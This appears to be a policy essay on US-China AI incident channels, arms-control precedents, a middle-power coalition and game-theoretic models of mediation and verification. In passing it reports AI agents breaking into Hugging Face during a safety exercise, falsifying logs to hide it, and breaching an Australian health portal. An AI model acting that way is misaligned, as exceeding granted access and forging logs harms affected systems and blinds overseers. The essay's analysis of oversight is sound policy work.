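Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a Chinese government website and damaged nothing would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold would make each government reveal how often its country's systems fail, while a high one might mean that officials first use the line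 in the middle of a crisis.

A channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves out countries such as Australia, even when their own systems are attacked. In recent accidents, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Who answers depends partly on the threshold. Triolo suggests technical staff, perhaps at the countries' existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel may therefore need both engineers who can read log files and a rule for when they alert the leaders.

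Disclosure is the hardest of the three. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks how either government would assure the other that a rogue agent in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A call alone can't provide that assurance, because a government behind an attack would also say it was an accident.

Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI agent in a power company's network and think there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing sent it deliberately. If Beijing would claim an accident in either case, its call leaves the figure at 20 per cent. Now suppose that Beijing also hands over the agent's activity logs. If an innocent government could always supply convincing logs, and an attacker could forge them only half the time, convincing logs would reduce the chance of an attack to:

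(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.11, or 11 per cent

A warning sent before the Americans notice the agent would be stronger evidence of an accident, because it would spoil a real attack. If an attacker would send an early warning one time in 20, and a government with a genuine accident would send one half the time, a warning would reduce the probability of an attack to about 2 per cent. Silence would raise it to about 32 per cent, so a channel could increase suspicion if one side failed to use it.

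These numbers are illustrative, and real logs may be less reliable than the example assumes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a government could unknowingly pass on false evidence. Genuine logs might also reveal how a company's best system works, so a government has reason to send as little as possible.

### What the Cold War rivals did without a referee

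According to Berkowitz, some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original was actually a teleprinter link, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when urgent messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. They signed the agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the line ten weeks later. The agreement specified the route and equipment and committed each government to delivering messages promptly to its leader. The AI channel has no comparable public text.

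During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack. An AI incident channel would have a similar purpose. The hotline's cable passed through neutral Sweden and Finland, but the messages were encrypted and neither country had any say in them.

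The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a more important precedent, because it included inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each country could make up to 20 short-notice inspections of the other's sites a year at first, and up to 185 over 13 years. Inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after they had landed. Americans also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

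The INF inspections seriously weaken the case for third-state verifiers. The United States and the Soviet Union both had good reason to fear spies, yet each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories for years. If Washington and Beijing wanted an AI agreement badly enough, they might accept similar inspections.

The comparison is far from exact, however. The missiles were about to be scrapped, so their secrets were losing value, whereas an AI inspector would enter a data centre full of software that a company still depended on. Missiles were also easier to count than software. And the two superpowers took 24 years to get from the hotline to these inspections, far longer than the American lead in AI, which is six to nine months.

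The treaty also shows that disputes can go unresolved without a neutral party to judge them. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, and a joint commission of the parties failed to settle the dispute. Washington withdrew in 2019. A neutral inspectorate might not have saved the treaty, but it could have given other governments an independent account of the facts.

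### Promises that nobody can check yet

Critics of the direct route point out that neither government has offered a way to verify anything announced in 2026. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military agreement. A promise to report accidents is also difficult to check, because a concealed accident may never come to light. The talks may have raised each side's confidence in the other, but they have done almost nothing to increase the chance of detecting a violation. A third state would also struggle to verify compliance, because neither army is likely to let Swiss inspectors watch its commanders make decisions.

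Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office, and his successor will not inherit his friendship with Xi. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in the same article, expects a more confrontational period once the new Congress sits in January, with Democrats pressing for stricter chip controls.

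The official talks that began in Geneva in 2024 also started with a promise between two presidents, and they stopped after a single session. Supporters of the present talks can answer that these talks have a specific task (the incident channel) and a senior official on each side to push it forward. But those officials also handle trade, so a tariff dispute could now stop the AI talks as well. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

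Some analysts doubt that Beijing wants results. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, said in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that the Communist Party's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was describing relations as a whole, but AI talks would suit that purpose well, since both governments could look responsible while their companies continued developing AI. Washington has been open about its own intention to continue. Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead in the same interview in which he announced the military agreement.

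Sceptics of mediation can reasonably reply that a better host wouldn't get either government to concede more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If McGuire and Chan are right, the talks have achieved little because neither government wants to give up much.

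### What would show that a third party is needed

Evidence that Washington and Beijing need a mediator would have to show that both governments wanted an agreement and could not complete it alone. The failure of direct talks would not be enough, because the talks could have failed for lack of interest.

The clearest sign that Washington and Beijing need a third party would be a deadlock over access. They might agree on a limit for training runs, for example, but each refuse to admit the other's inspectors. If both would accept inspectors from a third country, the case for neutral verifiers would be strong. That case would be much weaker if they exchanged inspectors, as the Americans and Soviets did, or shared safety tests that each could repeat at home.

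A disputed accident could also settle the question. If Beijing sent logs through the incident channel and Washington suspected they were forged, a laboratory that both trusted could examine them. This would help only if the two governments had chosen the laboratory before the accident, because during a crisis each would probably distrust any expert the other proposed.

Whether Washington and Beijing need a convener may become clear sooner. If the trade truce lapses in January and the AI talks stop with it, but officials on both sides still say they want to discuss accidents, an invitation from Switzerland or Singapore would let them resume without either side having to ask. If the AI talks continue through a tariff fight, which the 2024 dialogue never did, the two governments will have less need of a host.

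## The case for a coalition that presses both powers

Hosts, inspectors and custodians can do little until Washington and Beijing want their help. Advocates of a coalition think other states should stop waiting, because AI made in the two leading countries can harm everyone else. Australia, for example, is not part of the AI incident channel, even though its health data portal was breached. Bessent has not listed a slowdown among the subjects for the US-Chinese dialogue, and a host with nothing to trade can't add it.

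The members of such a coalition are usually called "middle powers". Scholars have never agreed on the term's meaning, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. Here it means any state with some economic or diplomatic weight but no prospect of matching the United States or China in AI.

### What a bloc could do that a host cannot

A middle power that confronts either country alone starts from a weak position. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) calculates which side has more power in each trading relationship among 80 economies. In its 2022 data, the United States has the advantage over all 79 others, and China has it over everyone except the United States. Among the past decisions to use trade as a weapon that the paper examines, coalitions had the advantage over their target in 22 of 24 cases, while states retaliating against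 someone else's measures had it in only three of nine. These figures measure relative power, not whether states got their way, and a coalition against Washington would lack the strongest trading economy.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a coalition could change both powers' incentives by imposing a penalty, s, on any power that races. Racing alone is then worth 5 − s, and racing against a rival who also races is worth 2 − s. If s is greater than 1, a power that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. If s is greater than 2, it does better by holding back whatever the rival does, so neither government has to trust the other. Unlike a deposit of chips in a neutral data centre, this penalty doesn't need the consent of the state it falls on.

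Uneven penalties could make things worse. If the coalition could impose a penalty of 3 on the United States but only 0.5 on China, the United States would hold back and China would race, because China would get 4.5 by racing alone and 4 by holding back too. The United States would get 0, compared with the 2 it gets when both race and there is no coalition. It would therefore have a strong reason to stop the coalition from forming.

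### What other states could withhold

Chipmaking gives middle powers their strongest leverage. ASML, a Dutch company, has a lithography monopoly that depends on German optics. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips and memory, and Japan supplies essential chemicals. But ASML also relies on light sources made in California, so Washington could retaliate at once. Penalties would also be uneven, because ASML has never sold its most advanced machines to China, which leaves less to withhold from Beijing than from the American companies that buy Taiwanese chips. An embargo would also leave millions of installed chips running. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that this leverage is real but calls using it "economically suicidal".

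Market access matters most for the European Union. A company that has to change how it develops a model in order to sell it in Europe may use the changed model everywhere, because building two versions costs too much. This is known as the Brussels effect. Leicht thinks it worked best when technical rules drew little political attention, and that this time has passed. A developer that finds a European rule burdensome can now ask the US government to threaten retaliation. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, is more hopeful about existing law. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could restrain the companies now by enforcing their own rules, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

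Countries with spare land and electricity could refuse to host data centres. American companies have invested heavily abroad, but a company refused by one country can usually build in another, or at home. Countries with sites to offer also want the business. In November Norway and Britain agreed to explore joint work on computing infrastructure, drawing on their strengths in clean energy, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

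The middle powers also outnumber the United States and China in the UN General Assembly, where the two hold only 2 of 193 votes. The Assembly can give a demand legitimacy, but its resolutions do not generally bind states, and either power can veto binding measures in the Security Council. Leicht concludes that the UN has no real power over an issue if a major power objects.

| Source of leverage | Singapore | Switzerland |
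|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking | Makes about a tenth of the world's chips, mostly less advanced ones, in largely foreign-owned factories | Makes specialised parts, such as vacuum valves for chip factories |
| Market access | Six million people; more weight through Southeast Asia's regional bloc, ASEAN | Nine million people, outside the EU |
| Data-centre sites | Very little spare land or power | Some capacity, but no dominant position |
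| UN votes | One vote, and influence in the Forum of Small States, which it founded in 1992 | One vote, and the UN's European headquarters in Geneva |

Neither country could hurt the two powers much by itself. Singapore has more to gain from a bloc, and it will chair ASEAN in 2027. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, points out that the 11 members together are the world's fifth-largest economy, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. He would still have to persuade the other ten members to use that economic weight on AI.

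### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The closest thing to such a coalition began on 21 September 2026, when Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched a joint statement. The official text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
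- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed levels of capability.

The launch list has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and the Netherlands, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The United States, China, Britain, France and Switzerland are not on it. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that Japan and India were also missing. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety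 cooperation*, nine more countries had signed by late October, which brings the total to about 30. The United States and China had still not signed.

The Call is a weak instrument of pressure. Its signatories ask nobody to slow down and haven't threatened to withhold anything, and crossing a capability threshold would only lead to a meeting. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. The Netherlands and Germany bring the lithography industry, but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which control much of the rest of the chip supply, were missing at launch. Norway, which co-leads the Call, has recently joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. That ties Norwegian industry more closely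 to the American supply chain, so Norway is unlikely to threaten to cut it.

The Call has at least continued beyond its launch. Leaders from 31 countries attended an online meeting that Støre and Stubb held on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that experts from interested states will now discuss possible international mechanisms. Wong proposed starting with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses. Airlines already share reports of near misses.

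In November, France launched a separate appeal to companies and governments, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Six countries, including Norway and Finland, and ten AI companies backed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and be able to shut their systems down. The French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Still, two of the leading American developers made promises to foreign governments even though their own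 government had not signed.

### Singapore's idea for a UN convention

Five days after the Call, Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that states should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. He also suggested an AI institution with some of the International Telecommunication Union's role in setting technical standards and some of the IAEA's role in verification.

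Balakrishnan does not want the convention to stop AI development. He said it is too late for that because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the "huge financial incentives" for companies that already have frontier models. He had explained China's side of that rivalry the day before at the Asia Society in New York, saying that China missed the industrial revolution and then suffered more than a century of humiliation, so it won't let anyone get in its way this time. He admitted that he was "projecting into China's motivations". The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reports both speeches.

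His alternative is to build safeguards while development continues. He compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes and traffic lights that mean the same thing to drivers in New York and Beijing. He said rules give countries the confidence to "move faster". This makes Singapore an odd member of any coalition for slowing the race. Its government wants the testing, limits on autonomous systems and human control that safety advocates want, but it presents them as a way to make fast development safe.

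Advocates of a harder line can answer that Balakrishnan assumes the two countries' incentives are fixed, when a coalition is meant to change them. Rivalry and profit explain why neither country will stop voluntarily, but one or both might stop if the rest of the world penalised racing heavily enough. His view looks stronger as a judgement about what governments are willing to do, since none of the Call's signatories has proposed penalties.

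A convention would also take time. Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions came into force only in 2005, and the United States never ratified them. Balakrishnan told reporters after his speech that it was too early to say whether an AI convention was necessary. In the meantime, according to CNA, he wants scientists to agree on what AI can do and how to test it, and governments to set up a way to report serious incidents quickly across borders, even while they disagree about regulation.

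He also called for a "flexible coalition" of states that would go ahead and let others join later. One of his examples was the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which 11 countries concluded after the United States abandoned the original version in 2017. It shows that middle powers can make rules without the United States, which has stayed out ever since. But a trade agreement is still useful to its members without the largest economy, while an agreement to slow frontier AI would do little if the countries building the AI stayed outside.

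### A plan to make both powers stop

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have a far more forceful plan. It aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and doesn't assume that either superpower will cooperate at first. Leicht rejects the plan but calls it an "admirably honest" account of what outside pressure would require.

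The plan works in stages:

1. States sign a binding agreement, which takes effect only when its members have at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
3. If a non-member crosses an agreed red line in AI research, every member imposes the penalty set for that line. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation.
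4. In the most extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and may claim a right of self-defence.

A country can escape the penalties by joining a verification system, and the plan would borrow the inspection articles for that system from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China and expect them to bring in other countries, with sanctions if necessary, while Conjecture and ControlAI start with the other countries.

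The strongest part of the plan is how it addresses small states' fear of acting alone. No member has to impose costly measures until the coalition is large enough to matter. Members announce the penalties in advance and apply them together, so a superpower would have to spread any retaliation across all of them. The coalition could also grow quickly near the end, because if one superpower joined, the other would face its rival and most of its trading partners at once.

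However, reaching the starting size would be hard. By a rough calculation from national statistics, the 20 countries that launched the Call have about 15 per cent of the world's output but only 6 per cent of its people. Counting the whole EU raises those shares to about 25 per cent of output and 9 per cent of people. Adding India would then take the coalition past both thresholds, but India did not sign even the non-binding Call at launch.

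Keeping members in would be harder still. Leicht objects that the plan has "no off-ramps" and greatly rewards any state that defects. The United States could offer one member cheap chips or military protection while threatening another with tariffs. Suppose that staying costs a country 2 per cent of its yearly income, and that its departure would lower the coalition's chance of success from 50 to 48 per cent. The country then gains from staying only if it values success at more than a year's income. If Washington adds an offer worth another 1 per cent, that threshold rises to a year and a half's income. A government that expects superintelligence to end its independence, or its people's lives, would still stay, but one that merely thinks AI is risky probably would not.

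Supporters of the plan accept that it needs this much conviction, and suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. These might hold a coalition together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

Another weakness, acknowledged in the plan, is timing. A government that thinks superintelligence is close may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of permanent dominance. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 5, the penalty would have to exceed 16 to make restraint attractive. The last resort would then be self-defence against two countries with nuclear weapons. The legal argument for this would also be contentious, since the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and training an AI model doesn't obviously qualify.

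In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, makes a gentler argument from the premise that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If Washington and Beijing both believed this outcome was likely, they would be in an assurance game and would need less coercion. The more coercive plan is for a world in which at least one of them doesn't believe it, which is where the coalition would need to be strongest.

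### Other uses for the same leverage

Some analysts argue that middle powers should use their limited leverage to advance their own interests. Leicht wants them to prepare for misuse of AI, protect their economies and strengthen their strategic position. He thinks public campaigns to constrain American companies from abroad have already damaged the cause of AI safety in the United States, where opponents can portray it as foreign interference. Forethought proposes that middle powers build factories, robots and semiconductor plants that powerful AI will need, and use them to secure access to frontier models and guarantees of independence. Chatham House describes another option, in which a state commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for access and security.

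These strategies compete with a coalition, because a country can't easily threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment from the United States while offering the same equipment in exchange for American protection. They also help explain why governments readily sign statements but rarely make threats, since each may expect a better private deal than the group could win for it.

### Pressing and mediating at the same time

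A state that presses both powers may find it harder to mediate between them. A mediator needs each side to reveal what it could accept, and neither will confide in a government that might use that information to design sanctions. Under the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, Singapore would be restricting trade with the same countries it was trying to mediate between. Switzerland also can't join a coalition that reserves the right to use force against a rival, because it is permanently neutral.

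Even a mild demand can favour one side. Beijing wants a central role for the UN, and Trump opposes global regulation. The Call's proposal to explore an international institution is therefore closer to China's position, although China has not signed. If a Singaporean diplomat later offered to draft terms for both governments, they might have to explain Singapore's signature in Washington.

A party to a dispute may dismiss such an offer, as Støre and Stubb found after they spoke by telephone with Vladimir Putin about the war in Ukraine on 27 October. They wanted to make sure he heard European views as well as American ones. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said the call had brought nothing new and that European countries just wanted a part in the negotiations, according to Ziarul de Gardă's *Premierul Norvegiei spune că apelul telefonic cu Putin a fost un efort*. But both men lead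 NATO countries that support Ukraine, so they started with much less credibility in Moscow than Singapore has in Washington or Beijing.

There is also good evidence that Singapore and Switzerland can take public positions together and still host both powers. In May 2024 they signed a ministerial statement in Seoul on severe AI risks. The United States signed it too, but China is not on the list of signatories published by the UK government. A year later Chinese negotiators still came to Geneva to discuss tariffs, and Chinese scientists still helped to draft the Singapore Consensus. The two countries' joint appeal over World Trade Organization rules that May did not end their usefulness as hosts either.

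Applying some pressure may even help a mediator, since research on mediation finds that leverage can matter as much as impartiality. During the Cold War, neutral states negotiated as a group in the Helsinki process. The leaders of the Six-Nation Initiative urged the superpowers to stop nuclear tests and offered to help monitor a halt.

Whether a state can press both powers and still mediate between them probably depends on what it demands and what it threatens. Signing the Call commits Singapore to testing, common standards and incident reports, which it was already promoting, and the text names neither power. Wong described the aim as finding "practical ways to build common ground" and bringing more countries along, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Singapore can do this and still host talks, but it could not do so while administering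 sanctions, at least if the talks were about the conduct that the sanctions punish.

States could also take different roles, with Singapore working inside the coalition and Switzerland, which was not on the launch list, staying outside it to host talks. Britain was not on the list either, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. Beijing would have reason to doubt a close American ally as a broker, but Britain has a strong AI testing institute and has agreed with Norway to explore how their initiatives could strengthen international cooperation on AI.

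Wong's pilot for incident reports would let Singapore try both roles without a large commitment. The coalition could work out what a report should contain and how to protect company secrets, and Singapore could then offer the tested format to Washington and Beijing for their own channel. Singapore would have to keep the pilot separate from any penalties. If a report could trigger sanctions, companies would hide their failures, and the two powers would treat the format as a demand for evidence against themselves.

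## Can a mediator without power change what rivals do?

Singapore and Switzerland cannot punish the United States or China, and they have little to offer either as a reward. Any influence they have must come from what they know and whether Washington and Beijing believe them. How much that influence can achieve depends on what is keeping Washington and Beijing from slowing down, and the five positions differ on that.

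Supporters of neutral talks think rivals race because they are unsure of each other's intentions. Supporters of verification think they race because neither side can trust the other's promises. Advocates of a coalition suspect that at least one government simply prefers to race.

| Obstacle | What would remove it | What a mediator without leverage can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown intentions | Believable evidence of the rival's plans | Supply it, if the mediator has its own evidence and a reason to be honest |
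| Doubtful promises | Discovery of cheating before it pays | Help as an inspector, but not by carrying messages |
| A preference for racing | Rewards, penalties or a new view of what winning is worth | Little, except to supply evidence about the dangers |

### How good a reassurance has to be

In the assurance game, restraint is the better choice only if the rival will also restrain with a probability of at least two-thirds. Suppose Washington puts that probability at one-half. A Swiss diplomat then reports that Beijing will restrain, and such reports are right 80 per cent of the time, whatever Beijing intends. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives Washington's new estimate:

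(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

This estimate is above the two-thirds threshold, so Washington should hold back. If the diplomat's reports were right only 60 per cent of the time, the estimate would rise only to 0.6, below the threshold, and Washington should still race.

| Belief before a favourable report | After a report that is right 60% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
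|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 63% | 79% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 60% | 69% | 86% | 93% |

A weak report can therefore change the decision only of a government already close to the threshold. Two weak reports can do more. If Singapore and Switzerland each sent a favourable report that was right 60 per cent of the time, Washington's estimate would rise from 50 to 69 per cent, which is just enough. But the reports would have to rest on different evidence, because the second would add nothing if both diplomats had spoken to the same Chinese official.

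An honest mediator will sometimes have bad news. If the diplomat whose reports are right 80 per cent of the time says that Beijing will race, Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing will hold back falls to 20 per cent. Both governments also need reassurance at the same time. If Washington learns that Beijing has been told the United States will race, it should expect Beijing to race too, however willing Beijing was to hold back before.

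### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

These calculations assume that the mediator tells the truth. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied when a mediator would have a reason to do so in *The Honest Broker* (2005), an early version of a paper he published in 2006. In his model, two players mistrust each other. Each has the payoffs of either the assurance game or the prisoner's dilemma, and neither knows which the other has. The mediator has some independent evidence about each player and privately tells each one whether the other seems trustworthy.

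Suppose the mediator values joint restraint at 1 and every other outcome at 0. Beijing is ready to hold back if Washington does, but the mediator's evidence suggests only a 20 per cent chance that Washington will. If the mediator warns Beijing, Beijing races and the mediator gets 0. If it vouches for Washington and Beijing believes it, the mediator gets 0.2 on average. The mediator therefore does better by vouching, whether its evidence is good or bad. Beijing can work this out, so it ignores the reassurance.

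Now suppose the mediator also dislikes one side exploiting the other, and counts that outcome as −1. With the same poor evidence, vouching is worth 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, so the mediator prefers to warn Beijing. If the evidence gave an 80 per cent chance that Washington would restrain, vouching would be worth 0.6, so the mediator would vouch. Beijing now has a reason to listen, because what the mediator says depends on its evidence. In this example, the mediator stays honest as long as it counts exploitation as worse than −0.25 but not as bad as −4. If it dislikes exploitation less than that, it always vouches, and if it dislikes it more, it never does.

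Kydd calls this property exploitation aversion. A mediator that favours one side lacks it, because such a mediator would encourage the other side to cooperate even when it expected the favoured side to cheat. In the published version, Kydd (2006) concludes that in a single round of talks a mediator can build trust only if it cares about the issue, prefers a moderate outcome and does not find conflict too damaging.

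Neutral states usually present themselves as disinterested, which can make them less credible as mediators. A Swiss envoy who says that Switzerland wants only an end to the race gives both governments a reason to discount what she tells them. She would be more convincing if she explained that a world dominated by any one AI power would be bad for Switzerland. Small states can say this sincerely, since they would have little protection against a state that had won by cheating. A government that thinks an unrestrained race will probably kill everyone is harder to trust as a mediator, because it may feel justified in saying anything that could slow the race.

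Reputation can make up for some of this. In a repeated version of Kydd's model, the parties never again hire a mediator that vouches for someone who then cheats, so the hope of future work can keep even a slightly biased mediator honest. Kydd suggests that states which specialise in resolving conflicts, such as the Scandinavian countries, could give their diplomats this incentive, and the same reasoning applies to Switzerland and Singapore. President Clinton had less to lose when he mediated between Israelis and Palestinians at Camp David in 2000, because success would have brought a huge reward and he could hardly expect another such chance. But reputation works only if false assurances are discovered, and nobody will blame a mediator for saying there would be no secret training run if the run is never found.

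A mediator may also have to tell one side how determined the other is, and bias can make it more believable. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, models a government that must decide how much to concede to a rival that may be willing to fight. If the government believes a warning that the rival will fight, it concedes more and war becomes less likely. A mediator who wants only peace would therefore give this warning whatever it believed, so the government learns nothing from it. A mediator who shares the government's interests would not recommend an unnecessary concession, so the government can believe its warning.

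Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler that the British would fight for the Falkland Islands. This was true, but the Argentines did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Russia's warning worked because its interests were close to Serbia's, although he notes that another scholar disputes this.

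If Beijing threatened to leave AI talks unless Washington relaxed its controls on chips, a neutral Swiss diplomat would struggle to convince Washington that the threat was real. Britain, as an American ally, might do better. Likewise, Beijing would need to hear that an American threat was real from a government it saw as sympathetic to China. So the best mediator for convincing a rival that a threat is real may not be the best one for building trust.

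### When a go-between knows only what it hears

Kydd assumes that the mediator already has useful evidence. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) study a mediator that knows only what the two sides choose to tell it. They prove that in a broad class of disputes such a mediator can achieve only what the two sides could achieve by talking directly.

Their example is a dispute over something worth 1. In a war, country 1 would have a 40 per cent chance of winning everything and would suffer damage worth 0.1. Country 2 would suffer damage worth either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. Country 1 can propose to keep 0.5, which country 2 will always accept, or to keep 0.9, which country 2 will accept only if its damage from war would be 0.5. The second proposal is worth more to country 1 on average (0.6 rather than 0.5), so country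 1 makes it and accepts a 50 per cent risk of war.

Country 2 could prevent the war by revealing what war would truly cost it, but if that cost is 0.5, it gains 0.4 by pretending it is 0.1. It has the same reason to lie to a mediator who might pass the answer on. If the mediator would never pass it on convincingly, country 2 can safely be honest, but then country 1 learns nothing. Fey and Ramsay show that this problem exists whatever the mediator prefers and however many times it travels between the capitals.

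Something similar happens in the assurance game. A government that has decided to race will promise restraint to a Singaporean diplomat as readily as it would to its rival.

The theorem has several exceptions, including objective facts that an outsider can investigate, such as how much oil lies under a disputed territory. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, whom the United States sent to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. He brought American intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested that neither country would gain from a war. The equivalent for AI would be a repeatable test in which a safeguard fails. A small state can supply one if its scientists have access to good enough models.

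Fey and Ramsay also exempt monitoring from their argument, because an inspector observes what a state does and does not have to ask what it wants. They accept that a go-between can be useful when governments cannot meet openly. Norway, for example, helped Israel's government hold secret talks with the Palestinians that it would have found very difficult to hold in public. Washington and Beijing do not need a go-between for this reason now, since their officials and presidents already meet.

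A mediator without power may also help by keeping what each side says confidential. Horner, Morelli and Squintani find that a mediator who can only make recommendations can sometimes do as well as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement. The mediator hears from each side in confidence, then recommends terms that do not reveal to a strong party that its opponent is weak. Simple direct talks can't do this because anything one side admits reaches the other.

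The two results differ partly because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. Fey and Ramsay study uncertainty about how much a side is willing to suffer, and they note that Horner and colleagues reached other conclusions by studying uncertainty about who would win. Washington and Beijing probably have both kinds, since each is unsure how badly the other wants the lead and how strong the unreleased models of the other's companies are. A discreet mediator has a better chance of helping with uncertainty about the models. It could hear privately what each side's unreleased models can do and propose a limit without telling either government how far behind it was.

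### How long cheating can go unseen

Even if a report of Beijing's intentions is honest today, Beijing may act differently next year. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each side cheats because it gets 5 from racing while the other holds back, and only 4 if both hold back. But governments make this choice repeatedly, and the fear of losing future cooperation can keep them to an agreement.

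Suppose that each side restrains until it discovers cheating and then races for good. A cheater whom nobody notices for L periods gets 5 in each of them and 2 in every period after that. Let d be the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. Steady restraint is worth 4 per period. With later periods weighted in the same way, cheating is worth an average of:

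5(1 − d^L) + 2d^L = 5 − 3d^L

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when d^L is at least one-third. The chance of catching a cheat in a single round has the same threshold, so delaying discovery weakens deterrence about as much as making discovery less likely.

| Weight on the next period (d) | Longest delay at which restraint still holds |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 periods |
| 0.9 | 10 periods |
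| 0.8 | 4 periods |
| 0.7 | 3 periods |
| 0.5 | 1 period |

If a period is a month, a government with a weight of 0.9 will keep the agreement even if its cheating would go unnoticed for ten months. With a weight of 0.7, it will keep the agreement only if inspectors would catch its cheating within three months. The weight reflects both patience and the chance that the agreement will still matter next month. A president who cares about the future but sees a 30 per cent chance each month that the race will be over, or that the next government will tear up the deal, behaves as if the weight were at most 0.7.

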